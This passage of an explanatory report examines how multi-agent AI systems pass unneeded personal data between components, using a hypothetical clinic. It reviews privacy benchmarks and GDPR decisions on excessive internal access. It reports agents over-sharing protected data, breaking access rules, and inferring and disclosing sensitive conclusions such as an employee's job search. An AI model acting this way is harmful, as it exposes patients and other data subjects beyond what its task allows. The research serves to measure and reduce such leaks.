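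Healthcare had the highest rate of over-sharing in messages, at 87.1%, although only 24.7% of its final outputs contained an unneeded field. In a smaller test of 100 tasks per model, agents sent protected data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of tasks. The logs contained protected data even more often, because models wrote about it in their reasoning and then did not send it.

### What the 69% figure means

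El Yagoubi and colleagues counted a run if at least one field outside the allowed set appeared, and did not record how many fields each run passed on. A typical task has 26 unneeded fields, so the agents could have shared anywhere from 2.6% of all the unneeded fields, if every counted run passed on just one in its messages, to 68.8%, if every counted run passed on all 26. The clinic's coordinator, which always sends the whole record, would score 100% on this measure, as would a coordinator that added one unnecessary birth date to each message.

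The result also depends on the allowed set, which two experts fixed before the runs. They included a field only if both thought it necessary, and a narrower set produces more violations. One table in the paper treats every sensitive field as unauthorised inside the system, which contradicts having an allowed set. If the software applied that rule, it also counted necessary sharing as a violation.

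The allowed set may also be too generous, because it is defined for a task and a channel rather than for each agent. If booking an appointment requires a phone number for the reminder, a message that gives the number to the scheduler could pass as allowed. An assessment of each component's needs would count that message as over-sharing, because the scheduler doesn't need the number.

It is also unclear whether the judge's errors raise or lower the measured rates overall. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the judge misses some leaks, but false alarms push the rates up. If a run contains five clean pieces of text and the errors are independent, a 4.8% false-alarm rate gives the run a 22% chance of at least one false alarm.

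A larger problem is that the paper reports two very different rates for ordinary use. In the main experiment, 69.3% of the 2,485 runs without attacks over-shared in messages. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks, also without attacks, 28% to 35% of runs did. The researchers attribute the gap between the smaller test and the main experiment's 68.8% to the attacks in the main experiment, but their own results contradict this, because runs under the strongest attacks over-shared slightly less often (66.3%) than runs without attacks. The cause may be the choice of tasks or settings. Until someone identifies it, the rate for these models in ordinary use could be closer to 30% than to 70%.

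The breakdown of detections is also hard to reconcile with the main result. According to the paper, the language-model judge found 82% of the leaks, but the counts behind this percentage add up to only 226 detections, while more than 3,400 runs over-shared in messages.

The comparison between messages and outputs is more reliable than either rate alone, because the researchers took both from the same runs and searched them in the same way. Messages over-shared more often than outputs with every model, in every domain, and with or without an attack. This supports checking messages, but a clinic can't infer from it how often its own agents over-share. The large-scale runs also involved only two agents, so they are weak evidence about the clinic's team of four.

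### What a check of the final output misses

In 41.7% of AgentLeak's two-agent runs, a message or memory entry contained over-shared data but the final output did not. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this as the share of violations that an output check misses. That understates their finding, because 41.7% is a share of all runs, including the 31% that did not over-share anywhere. Of the runs that did over-share, an output check would have missed about 60%.

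The benchmark *AgentSCOPE* (2026) shows the same pattern. It labels what an agent may exchange with its tools at each stage of a task. Across seven models, the vast majority of violations occurred at intermediate stages that do not appear in the output. *AgentSCOPE* also distinguishes privacy preserved by design from privacy preserved by accident. A patient's privacy is preserved by accident if, for example, the clinic's reminder writer has her diagnosis in its context but happens not to mention it.

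*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that completing a task was a poor sign that agents had kept to the rules. The study tested ten combinations of models and agent software on 210 ordinary tasks in eight domains. Each task had rules on which tools and files each agent could use and what it could pass on. The researchers recorded every tool call, file access and message in a log the agents could not alter. Most violations involved agents opening files or records they were not supposed to, or giving information to the wrong agent. Violations built up as runs grew longer.

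Reading a sample of appointment confirmations would therefore give the clinic almost no evidence that its Article 25 measures are effective. It would also have to read the delegation messages, tool calls and memory entries.

### Whether models reveal more to agents than to people

Models might over-share in messages because they are less cautious when the recipient is software. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested this with four of the AgentLeak models. Each of its 222 scenarios had a store of sensitive data, privacy instructions and a request for information. One sentence in the prompt described the recipient as either a human user or an automated agent. The answer format also varied between plain text and JSON, a structured format with a named field for each value.

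Across 3,464 responses, these percentages revealed protected data:

| Recipient in the prompt | Plain text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Human user | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| Automated agent | 94.8% | 83.1% |

In plain text, describing the recipient as an agent rather than a human raised the share of responses that revealed data by 11.5 percentage points. The increase was largest in healthcare, from 59% to 83%. In law and corporate work, the models revealed data in more than 96% of responses even to a human, which left little room for an increase.

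In JSON, the difference almost disappeared on average, but not for every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still revealed data more often to an agent than to a human (90.5% against 80.2%), while Llama 3.3 70B revealed data less often to an agent than to a human (59.9% against 69.4%). A structured format alone is therefore not a dependable safeguard.

The effect may not be specific to agents. In a follow-up with GPT-4o and 100 scenarios, the model revealed an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to an agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent was not statistically significant, so a technical setting may be enough to make the model reveal more. Llama 3.3 70B had shown the largest difference in the main experiment, but a similar follow-up with that model found no significant effect.

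El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that models learn caution mainly from training conversations with people and so are less cautious with machines. This is plausible, but their evidence from a model's internals comes from a preliminary test on one small Llama model.

The researchers wrote requests that pressed the models to disclose data, so the high rates in the table do not describe normal use. In a check without such pressure, the rate was 12%. The effect is also too small to explain all of the difference in AgentLeak, where over-sharing was 41.6 percentage points more common in messages than in final outputs. Much of the rest probably arises because a worker agent needs background that an appointment confirmation can leave out.

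### Data that become sensitive in combination

AgentLeak tests whether a protected field appears in a channel. Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026) point out in *Judging Before Propagation* that a disclosure that is acceptable by itself can still cause harm if it reveals something when combined with what the recipient already has, or if the recipient passes it on.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the first of these problems in a single agent with several tools. In its example, an employee asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for the lunch, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It concludes that the employee may be looking for a new job and includes this in the report to the manager.

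The researchers built 1,000 cases of this kind. The current version of the study covers six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On average, the models completed 98.0% of the tasks and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of their answers. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion required data from two tools to 93.4% when it required five.

Qiao and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of four of the models. In 11.0% of runs, the conclusion appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. If the clinic stores such reasoning in its log, the log could contain a guess about a patient's health that isn't in her record or in any message to her.

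Every case contains clues that fit together, so these rates do not estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. They show that a clinic cannot assess each field on its own. A specialist's name, a weekly appointment and a request for transport may each look harmless, but together they can suggest a particular illness.

### Agents that negotiate for different people

An agent has more reason to disclose private data when doing so helps it reach a deal. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) simulated 200 negotiations over matters such as budgets and admissions. Each negotiation involved three to seven agents, and each agent represented a different party with private information relevant to the outcome. A language model then judged how much of that information the other agents could infer from the conversation.

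GPT-5 revealed 35.1% of its private information when nobody had told it which items were private, and 25.0% when it had explicit instructions not to disclose them. These figures follow the paper's results table; the abstract gives the higher figure as the rate with explicit instructions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 56.0% and 50.7%. Most disclosures were hints. With explicit instructions, GPT-5 fully revealed only 5.0% of the items.

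MAGPIE measures over-sharing with recipients that belong to other parties, rather than internal over-sharing. Its setup is closer to the clinic's scheduler negotiating with an outside booking site's agent. The study suggests that telling the scheduler to keep diagnoses private would help but would not be enough.

### Results for models released in 2026

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant test of recent models. It uses 265 scenarios in which colleagues in one organisation share an agent system. In one task, a hospital has to decide whether to discharge a patient. If the physician reports that the patient is unstable, the system needs no other facts to decide.

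The researchers labelled every fact in two ways, by whether the task requires it and by which colleagues may know it. They compared a single agent that holds all the data with a team in which each colleague has an agent and a coordinator passes messages between them. In both designs, the instructions told the agents to give priority to privacy. The table shows the six models that were released in 2026 and are the newest from their developers in the study:

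| Model | Unneeded facts shared, single agent | Unneeded facts shared, with coordinator | Facts that reached the wrong colleague, with coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 15.6% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 16.1% | 11.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 18.1% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 43.0% | 22.6% | 13.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 35.3% | 16.0% |

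These rates look much lower than AgentLeak's, but they do not show that models have improved, because Gupta and colleagues counted facts, while AgentLeak counted runs with at least one unneeded field. Gupta and colleagues also tested no model from 2024.

Dividing the data among several agents reduced over-sharing for all six models, but the agents solved fewer tasks. The share of tasks solved fell from 83.3% to 71.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 76.3% to 33.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Every task could be solved without improper sharing, so the models could in principle have avoided this loss. Across all the models and designs in the main comparison, at least 80% of runs either shared something improperly or failed to collect a fact the task required.

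The researchers also gave agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol both private and shared memory, in a design without a coordinator. The agents then sent fewer messages and shared fewer unneeded facts in them, because they could look things up. But the share of facts that reached the wrong colleague rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. Someone who checked only the messages would have missed this increase and concluded that privacy had improved.

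### Larger teams and different frameworks

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, filled another gap in AgentLeak by testing teams of up to ten agents. They tracked one forbidden field in each of 485 AgentLeak scenarios, added agents that had no permission to see that field, and measured how often it reached them.

With Qwen3-32B and no attack, the field reached at least one added agent in 35.3% of runs when a coordinator directed six workers, and in 49.9% when seven agents worked in a hierarchy with two levels of coordinators. Adding agents did not always increase over-sharing. When all the agents could message one another, the rate was about 45% for teams of four, seven and ten.

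The choice of model made a bigger difference. Across the larger teams, the field reached an added agent in 9% to 12% of runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash, 21% to 24% with the older Llama 3.3 70B, and 57% to 66% with GPT-5-mini. A clinic therefore cannot assume that a newer model shares less.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also ran the same scenarios on eight frameworks, all with Qwen3-32B. The tracked field appeared without permission in 43.4% of the recorded events in AutoGen and in 21% to 26% in LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI. The rate was below 1% in Semantic Kernel, LlamaIndex, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Google ADK. El Yagoubi and colleagues had found similar rates in all four frameworks they measured and concluded that the problem was systemic. The newer results suggest that a controller can avoid much of the problem by choosing a different framework, at least with this model.

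Frameworks differ in how they carry data from agent to agent. In AutoGen, each agent has to repeat the data in a new message, while LangGraph keeps it in a shared state that later agents can read. In some runs of the hierarchy of seven, the field had to pass through another agent before it could reach any of the added ones. It did so in only 2.8% of those runs in AutoGen, compared with 60.3% in LangGraph. The researchers regard the difference in how the frameworks carry data as a likely explanation but have not ruled out others.

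Some of their figures should be read with caution. They report that the field reached an unauthorised recipient in about 85% of scenarios, but that unauthorised disclosure occurred through at least one channel in only 61% to 63%. By their definitions, the first figure should not exceed the second. The figures for added agents do not have this problem.

### Which data agents pass on

Both of these 2026 studies found that over-sharing varied with the type of information. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash, agents forwarded structured identifiers such as birth dates, phone numbers and account numbers at rates between 0% and 3.7%. They forwarded internal notes in 36.4% of cases and criminal history in 63.6%.

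Gupta and colleagues found a similar divide when GPT-5.6 Sol worked as a single agent. It shared only 0.2% of the personal details that had nothing to do with the task, but 42.9% of the facts that only seemed relevant and 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact it needed. For example, a colleague's calendar might show that she is unavailable from ten to eleven because of a medical appointment, when someone arranging a meeting needs only the time.

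The clinic's patient wrote such a sentence when she asked for an appointment her employer must not know about. A check for only policy numbers and diagnosis codes would miss that sentence if the coordinator passed it on.

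## Court and regulator decisions on excessive internal access

Courts and supervisory authorities decide whether the law allows agents to pass one another information they don't need. The decisions closest to this question concern human staff, such as nurses who could open any patient's record and support workers who could read every chat. A few others concern data that a company kept or copied unnecessarily.

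### Hospital staff who could open any record

The oldest case predates the GDPR and concerns a Finnish woman who worked as a nurse in a public hospital's eye clinic from 1989 to 1994. She was HIV-positive and a patient at the same hospital's infectious disease clinic. In early 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her illness. At the time, all hospital staff could look up diagnoses in the patient register. After she confided in her doctor that summer, the hospital allowed only the clinic treating her to access her record and listed her in the register under a false name.

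She later tried to find out who had opened her record, but the hospital could not tell her. Its system showed only the five most recent consultations, usually identified the department rather than the person, and deleted the list when the file returned to the archive. A Finnish appeal court believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks but rejected her claim for damages because it found no firm evidence that anyone had consulted the record unlawfully. It also ordered her to pay the health authority's legal costs.

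She then took Finland to the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights and is not an EU court. In *I v. Finland* (2008), the court held that the state had violated Article 8 of the Convention, the right to respect for private life. It did not require proof that a colleague had read her record. It found it decisive that the hospital's system did not comply with Finnish data protection law. Staff who were not treating the nurse could read her record, and nobody could check afterwards whether they had.

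The Finnish government argued that doctors often need records urgently, so a hospital cannot verify every request in advance and has to rely on instructions, the high moral standards of its staff and their legal duty of secrecy. The judges replied that the hospital could have restricted access to those treating the patient or kept a full log. They called for "practical and effective protection to exclude any possibility of unauthorised access" and awarded her €8,000 for distress, plus her costs.

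That standard is stricter than the one the CJEU later adopted in C-340/21, where it held that the GDPR requires controllers to manage risks, not eliminate them. The Convention also binds only states, so a patient of a private clinic could complain to the Strasbourg court only that the state had failed to protect her.

In July 2018, two months after the GDPR began to apply, the Portuguese authority (CNPD) fined the Barreiro-Montijo hospital centre €400,000. The hospital had 985 registered doctor profiles but only 296 doctors, according to Inside Privacy's *Portuguese hospital receives and contests 400,000 € fine for GDPR infringement*. Psychologists, dietitians and other staff used false profiles to access patient data, and doctors of any specialty could open every file. Techzine's *Portuguese hospital receives GDPR fine for inadequate patient data security* adds that nine social workers had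 access to clinical data and that a test profile gave unlimited access.

The CNPD did not publish the decision at the time, and accounts of its legal basis differ. *First penalties imposed under the GDPR in Portugal*, by the law firm Garrigues, attributes €300,000 to indiscriminate access to too much patient data and €100,000 to missing security measures. AuraQuantic, a software company, divides the €300,000 equally between data minimisation and confidentiality. The *Public Hospital* entry in Enforcement Tracker, an online database of fines, lists only confidentiality and security. Data minimisation fits the facts well, but the case is a weak precedent for it while the sources disagree.

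According to IAPP's *Portuguese hospital fined 400,000 euros for GDPR violations*, the hospital contested the fine, arguing that nobody had formally appointed the CNPD as the supervisory authority under the GDPR. The CNPD answered that existing Portuguese law already gave it that role.

In April 2018, HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, reported a data breach to the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. According to the law firm VBK's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens legt eerste boete onder de AVG op aan HagaZiekenhuis* (2019), 85 employees had looked at the medical record of a well-known Dutch person. The authority's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019) fined the hospital €460,000 and threatened further payments if it did not improve. The hospital had not required two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and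 had not checked its access logs regularly enough. A court later reduced the fine to €350,000, the amount now listed in Enforcement Tracker's *Haga Hospital*.

In November 2020, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the Amsterdam hospital OLVG €440,000 for the same two failings, in login security and log checks (*Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete*, 2020). Neither this fine nor the earlier one penalised the hospital for giving a job more access than it needed, such as letting every nurse open every file, which a hospital could still do with secure logins and careful log checks.

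### The Swedish requirement to analyse needs first

The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection audited how eight health care providers controlled staff access to patient data and fined seven of them between SEK 2.5 million and SEK 30 million (*Deficiencies in how healthcare providers control staff access to patient journal data*, 2020). None of the seven had limited staff access to what their tasks strictly required. The maximum fine for a Swedish public body is SEK 10 million, which partly explains the range.

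The largest fine, roughly €3 million, went to Capio S:t Göran, a privately run emergency hospital in Stockholm. The authority, then called Datainspektionen, gave its reasons in *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen och patientdatalagen* (2020). The hospital's main record system had 2,764 active users and held data on 492,264 patients. Staff first saw the records of their own clinic, but they could click through to everything else the hospital held on a patient, except what the patient had asked it to block.

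Capio made three arguments in its defence:

- *Emergencies.* The hospital receives about 100,000 emergency visits a year and cannot know in advance which information a doctor will need. Sweden's health care inspectorate had itself stressed the danger of access that is too narrow.
- *Active choices.* Staff had to confirm, click by click, that they were entitled to see records from another clinic.
- *Log checks.* The hospital recorded all access and reviewed the logs systematically.

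The authority accepted that emergency staff need extensive access, but objected that Capio had given such access to all clinical staff without first analysing each role's needs and the risks to patients. Capio said it had once carried out such an analysis but had not kept it. The documents it submitted in 2020 did not assess the needs of different jobs.

The authority also rejected the other two arguments. Active choices improve privacy but leave the records technically accessible to anyone who clicks. Although Capio's logs met the legal requirements, log checks cannot make up for permissions that are too broad.

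The decision refers to a risk of unauthorised access and unjustified spreading of data inside the hospital, and does not rest on any case of misuse. The authority reasoned that a controller can recognise unauthorised access only if it has first worked out which access is authorised. For a software component, an allowed set defines the authorised access, so that any other access can be recognised as unauthorised.

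This reasoning may not fully apply in other countries, because it relies partly on Sweden's Patient Data Act, which expressly requires providers to limit each user's access to what the job demands. The GDPR has no equally specific rule about staff accounts. Datainspektionen also relied on both laws when it fined Aleris Sjukvård SEK 15 million and Aleris Närsjukvård SEK 12 million after the same audits.

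### Support staff who could see every delivery rider

The Italian authority, the Garante, tied excessive internal access to data minimisation and Article 25 in two food delivery cases. One concerned Foodinho, a Glovo group company that delivers food through couriers known as riders. According to Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, the company's setup let authorised operators use data from two separate systems together, and any operator could open the chats and emails exchanged with riders without a further step. A considerable number of users had profiles that gave full access to riders' data.

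The Garante held in June 2021 that this configuration infringed Article 5(1)(c) and Article 25. It found a separate infringement of Article 32 because, from 2016 until the company introduced a restriction called "city permission", the systems by default let many operators see a large amount of data. It ordered Foodinho to decide who could access each category of data based on each person's assigned tasks.

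The €2.6 million fine gives little indication of how seriously the Garante took the access problem, because it also covered failures such as inadequate privacy notices and automated decisions made without safeguards. Foodinho appealed, and the dispute reached Italy's Court of Cassation in 2023.

A month after the Foodinho order, the Garante decided a similar case against Deliveroo's Italian company. Hunton's *Italian Garante Fines Deliveroo 2.5M Euros for Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* puts the number of riders at about 8,000. Operators could move from the order management system to the rider communication system, where they could also see information about every other rider. Staff who calculated riders' pay could see a map of each order, the percentage of orders a rider had accepted and when the rider last connected.

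Deliveroo said its operators needed simultaneous access to the systems to provide an efficient service. The Garante replied that the company had given no specific reason for this need and that the systems served different purposes. It again found infringements of Articles 5(1)(c) and 25.

Until July 2019, operators in other countries could also see Italian riders' data, and Italian operators could see data on riders abroad. The Garante treated this as a breach of Article 32. Deliveroo pointed to its employment contracts, its internal policies and a training session that covered minimisation. The Garante held that these measures were inadequate because staff had no specific instructions for using the systems. The clinic could face the same objection if its only safeguard were a line in the coordinator's prompt about sharing no more than necessary.

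The Garante fined Foodinho again in November 2024, after inspections in 2022 and 2023 (Garante Privacy, 2024). This time, riders' data, including their location, had also gone to outside companies (QuotidianoPiù, 2024), so the second case is less useful for judging purely internal access.

### Archives and copies that nobody needed

The cases about staff concerned who could open the data. Two others concerned data that stayed in a system, as the patient's diagnoses do in the clinic's log.

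Deutsche Wohnen, a large German landlord, stored tenants' records in an archive that had no function for deleting data the company no longer needed. The archive held payslips, bank statements, and tax and health insurance data, some of it years old. After an inspection in 2017, Berlin's data protection commissioner told the company to change the archive. In March 2019, she found that the archive still could not delete such data. She fined the company €14.5 million for infringing Article 25(1) and Article 5, although she had no evidence that anyone had misused the data.

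The company challenged the fine, and a Berlin court referred the case to the CJEU. In December 2023, the CJEU ruled that a fine requires intent or negligence, but it did not decide whether the archive was unlawful. The commissioner's reading of Article 25 is relevant to a system whose memory never expires, but the CJEU has not endorsed it.

In October 2022, the CJEU ruled on an unnecessary copy of customer data in case C-77/21, *Digi*. After a server fault in April 2018, the Hungarian internet and television provider Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019, an ethical hacker gained access to the data of about 322,000 people and told the company. The Hungarian authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000.

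The Court ruled separately on making the copy and on keeping it. Copying customer data to test a system and correct errors can be compatible with the purpose for which the company collected the data, because customers need the service to work. But once Digi had finished the tests and corrected the errors, the storage limitation principle required it to delete the copy, even though it still lawfully held the same data in its main database.

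The clinic's log raises both questions. Keeping a copy of a delegation message to help a developer find out why a booking failed may be compatible with running the booking service. A copy still in the log a year after the developer fixed the problem is hard to justify under *Digi*, even though the patient's record rightly remains in the main system.

### Which articles the decisions rest on

| Case | Excessive access or storage | Provisions | Sanction or award | Did an outsider obtain data? |
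|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I v Finland*, 2008 | All hospital staff could read a colleague's record | Article 8 of the Convention | €8,000 for distress, plus costs | No firm proof that anyone read the record |
| Barreiro, 2018 | 985 doctor profiles for 296 doctors | GDPR 5(1)(f) and 32, possibly 5(1)(c) | €400,000, contested | None reported |
| HagaZiekenhuis, 2019 | Weak logins and log checks | 32 | €460,000, later €350,000 | No, 85 employees looked |
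| Deutsche Wohnen, 2019 | Archive that could not delete | 5 and 25(1) | €14.5 million, contested | No evidence of misuse |
| OLVG, 2020 | Weak logins and log checks | 32 | €440,000 | None reported |
| Capio S:t Göran, 2020 | Clinical staff could open almost all records | 5(1)(f), 5(2) and 32 | SEK 30 million | None reported |
| Foodinho, 2021 | Operators could see all rider data | 5(1)(c), 25 and 32, among others | €2.6 million, contested | None reported |
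| Deliveroo, 2021 | Operators could see all riders in several countries | 5(1)(c), 25 and 32, among others | €2.5 million | Other companies in the group had access |
| *Digi*, 2022 | Test copy kept for nearly 18 months | 5(1)(b) and 5(1)(e) before the CJEU | About €248,000 | Yes, an ethical hacker |

Three of the decisions, Foodinho, Deliveroo and Deutsche Wohnen, apply Article 25. Each also applies Article 5, so none shows that an authority would penalise poor internal design if the processing otherwise complied with the Article 5 principles. The Irish finding against Facebook over data scraping rested on Article 25 alone, but in that case outsiders had collected the data.

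*Digi* is the clearest decision based on Article 5 without Article 25, because the questions before the CJEU concerned only purpose limitation and storage limitation. The Swedish decisions also cite Article 5, but for the principle of integrity and confidentiality, which largely overlaps with Article 32. They do not mention minimisation, although "limited to what the job requires" closely resembles it.

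Article 32 appears in six of the nine cases, and data minimisation in only two or three, depending on which account of the Barreiro fine is right. One reason may be the scope authorities set for their investigations. According to VBK, the HagaZiekenhuis inquiry focused mainly on whether the hospital had secured its records appropriately. The Swedish authority, now called Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten (2025), limited an inquiry into patient data in a hospital board's email service to security measures, and expressly did not examine whether the processing complied with the rest of the GDPR. Inquiries limited to security do not produce findings on minimisation, so the number of Article 32 decisions does not show that minimisation is a weaker ground.

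The Italian cases are the most useful for classifying over-sharing between agents. The Garante applied Articles 5(1)(c) and 25 where a role could see data it did not need for its task, and Article 32 where a system did not separate groups of users, such as operators in different countries. Under this approach, sending the patient's diagnoses to the reminder writer would mainly concern minimisation. If the clinic had two branches and the agents of each could read the other's shared memory, that would also raise a security question.

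### How far staff accounts resemble software components

Staff accounts and software components raise the same question under Articles 5(1)(c) and 25, namely whether a role needs all the data it can see. The controller decides in advance what a role can see, and anyone can compare that with what the role has to do. Deliveroo's payroll staff did not need a map of each order to calculate a rider's pay, and the clinic's reminder writer does not need a diagnosis to announce an appointment. The Garante asked Deliveroo for a specific reason why a role needed the data. An authority could ask the clinic for the same.

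The Swedish view of active choices also applies here. If the clinic leaves the full record in shared memory and instructs the scheduler to open only what it needs, the instruction resembles Capio's click-through screens. It may reduce how often the scheduler opens a diagnosis, but the scheduler can still open every one.

The comparison is weaker on harm. The Finnish nurse suffered because people she worked with seemed to know her diagnosis, and the 85 employees in The Hague had reason to be curious about a famous patient. The reminder-writing agent has no curiosity and no social contact with anyone. The data it receives can hurt a patient only if it ends up somewhere a person can read it or influences a decision about her. The clinic could fairly argue that this lowers the risk, which counts under both Article 25(1) and Article 32. It would still have to address the ways the data can get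 out, such as a careless text message, a log open to the IT department or an attacker's instructions hidden in a document.

In other respects, the agents' position is worse. The staff cases mostly penalise permission to see data, and much of that permission was never used. Capio's 2,764 users and 492,264 patients make about 1.36 billion possible pairings of a user with a patient. If 20 employees had a good reason to open the record at each of 100,000 emergency visits in a year, those visits would justify at most 2 million pairings, or about 0.15%. Nobody knows in how many of the other pairings the user opened the patient's record. The clinic's coordinator, by contrast, sends all 12 fields to all three workers at every booking, so the unnecessary processing takes place each time.

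A nurse also has a duty of secrecy and can lose her job or face prosecution for snooping. The Finnish government relied on such deterrents, without success. A language model may follow an instruction to be discreet, but it cannot be dismissed or prosecuted, so the clinic has even less reason than a hospital to depend on good behaviour.

Urgency is a better argument for giving broad access to people than to software. A doctor with an unconscious patient can't wait for an administrator to approve access to the patient's medication list, but a program can request one more field and receive it in a fraction of a second if a rule permits it. Urgency, Capio's strongest defence, would therefore help the clinic less, except where no rule covers an unusual request and a member of staff has to decide.

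The word "unauthorised" causes more difficulty. Article 32 covers unauthorised access and disclosure, among other risks, and an employee who opens a celebrity's file plainly lacks authority. The reminder writer, however, receives the record from the coordinator, which the clinic built, so the clinic could argue that it authorised every message its own system sends. The Swedish authority's reasoning offers an answer, since access has no proper basis if nobody has analysed the need for it, but no court has applied that reasoning to software. Decisions based on minimisation avoid the problem because Article 5(1)(c) limits data to what is necessary, whether or not anyone authorised more.

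For copies in memory and logs, *Digi* and *Deutsche Wohnen* are better guides than the staff cases because neither depended on an employee reading the data. A company's own systems create both test databases and context logs, and both can remain after they are needed because nobody remembers to empty them.

### What authorities have done about agents

So far, authorities have mainly issued guidance on agents, such as the AEPD's guide and the ICO's report. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has gone further by intervening with individual companies. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, reports on several weeks of talks with global technology companies for which the DPC is the lead EU authority.

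Several of these companies had planned to train their models on data that agents or similar tools extracted from private messages. The regulator told them that this would not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. It also told them not to train on special categories of data unless they fully complied with the GDPR. Several have made commitments on this too, but talks continue.

In its statement, the Data Protection Commission warns that connecting an agent to someone's email or direct messages opens up private data "on an unprecedented scale". The people who wrote to that person probably do not know that an agent can read their messages. The Commission also sees significant risks in connecting agents to services that hold health data.

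These warnings apply to the clinic's assistant that searches a patient's mailbox, but they do not establish what the system may do with a letter once the assistant has found it. The regulator describes the issues in its statement as specific to model training and does not rule on data flows between an agent system's components. A statement also carries less weight than a decision, because it establishes no facts about a particular company and finds no infringement that a court could review. The regulator plans to work with its European counterparts to assess other data protection issues with agents.

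None of the decisions in the table concerns messages between software agents, and no authority appears to have published one that does. Such a decision could have gone unnoticed, because dozens of national and regional authorities publish in their own languages and some, like Portugal's in the Barreiro case, do not publish every decision immediately. For now, a clinic that wants to know how an authority would judge its coordinator has to reason from decisions involving payroll clerks, nurses and a forgotten test database.

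## Whether internal over-sharing alone is an infringement

With no decision on messages between software agents, the clinic has to work out from the GDPR's text and related case law whether its coordinator breaks the law by sending the reminder writer a diagnosis that no outsider ever sees. El Yagoubi and colleagues faced the same question, because AgentLeak counts every unneeded field in an internal message as a leak. They distinguish three levels:

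- *Policy violation*: an agent passes on more data than the task requires, such as a full medical history when only the appointment date matters.
- *Risk amplification*: the extra data gives a compromised agent more to steal, and it may end up in a log or stay in the system longer than anyone intended.
- *Actual confidentiality breach*: the data reaches someone who should not have it, such as an attacker, an unintended outside service or the wrong user.

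AgentLeak mainly measures policy violations. El Yagoubi and colleagues claim that a policy violation alone "may constitute non-compliance" with laws that require minimisation by design, including Article 25. They do not claim that internal over-sharing is always a confidentiality breach. Of the two, only a confidentiality breach clearly resembles a personal data breach under the GDPR, which requires a breach of security.

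In the same discussion, they write that a policy violation "may be acceptable" if an organisation fully trusts its internal agents and secures its logs. They add that organisations must decide their own risk tolerance.

The two statements are hard to reconcile. If sending the diagnosis infringes the GDPR, trustworthy agents and a well-guarded log do not make it lawful. The clinic also cannot simply choose how much risk to tolerate, because Article 25 addresses the risk to patients. But if trust and security do make the message acceptable, over-sharing alone is not an infringement, and the only legal question is whether the data could leak.

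The paper's formal definitions do not resolve this, because they use a different scale. They treat data in an agent's context as only "internal exposure", which becomes leakage when the data crosses a trust boundary, for example into a log or an outside tool. A message between two trusted agents fits that definition of leakage poorly. Yet the same part of the paper describes data minimisation as limiting sharing "even among trusted internal entities", which rules out an exception based on trust. El Yagoubi and colleagues also note that their work is not legal guidance and that the legal status of data flows between agents remains open.

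The two statements are compatible if "acceptable" refers only to security. A clinic with trusted agents and secure logs would face less risk from attackers but could still infringe the GDPR.

### The argument for an infringement

The case against the clinic has five premises:

1. Passing personal data from one component to another is processing.
2. Data minimisation applies to each operation as well as to the processing as a whole.
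3. The component did not need the data for its task.
4. A system that regularly forwards unneeded data lacks effective measures to prevent this.
5. Neither Article 5 nor Article 25 requires an outsider, an attack or harm.

If all five premises are true, internal over-sharing alone can infringe both Article 5(1)(c) and Article 25. Without the premise about effective measures, the argument supports only an infringement of Article 5(1)(c).

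The argument that internal over-sharing alone is an infringement is strong against a system that over-shares at every booking. Its premise most open to dispute is that data minimisation applies to each operation. No court has yet decided whether it does for a system of this kind.

### Whether every function call would need justifying

Case law firmly supports the premise that passing data between components is processing. In *Pankki S*, the CJEU interpreted "any operation" in the GDPR's definition of processing broadly. Nobody disputed that the bank's staff had processed J.M.'s data by looking at it, even though they worked for the bank that held it. A program that copies a record into a message does at least as much with the data as an employee who looks at it.

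This premise may be too broad, however. Ordinary booking software passes data between functions, which are small units of code, thousands of times while handling one request. If the controller had to justify each transfer separately, nobody could comply, so a court might prefer a narrower definition of processing. The clinic could also point out that the examples in Article 4(2) include "disclosure by transmission" but not transmission inside a system.

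The argument from the wording is weak, because the list is not exhaustive and also includes retrieval, consultation and use. The practical problem is more serious, but it can be solved under the GDPR without narrowing the definition of processing. Processing can be a "set of operations", so the clinic can give a single justification for all the function calls behind one insurance check. The test in Recital 39 is also whether the purpose could *reasonably* be fulfilled by other means, and no software can run without copying data within a computer's memory.

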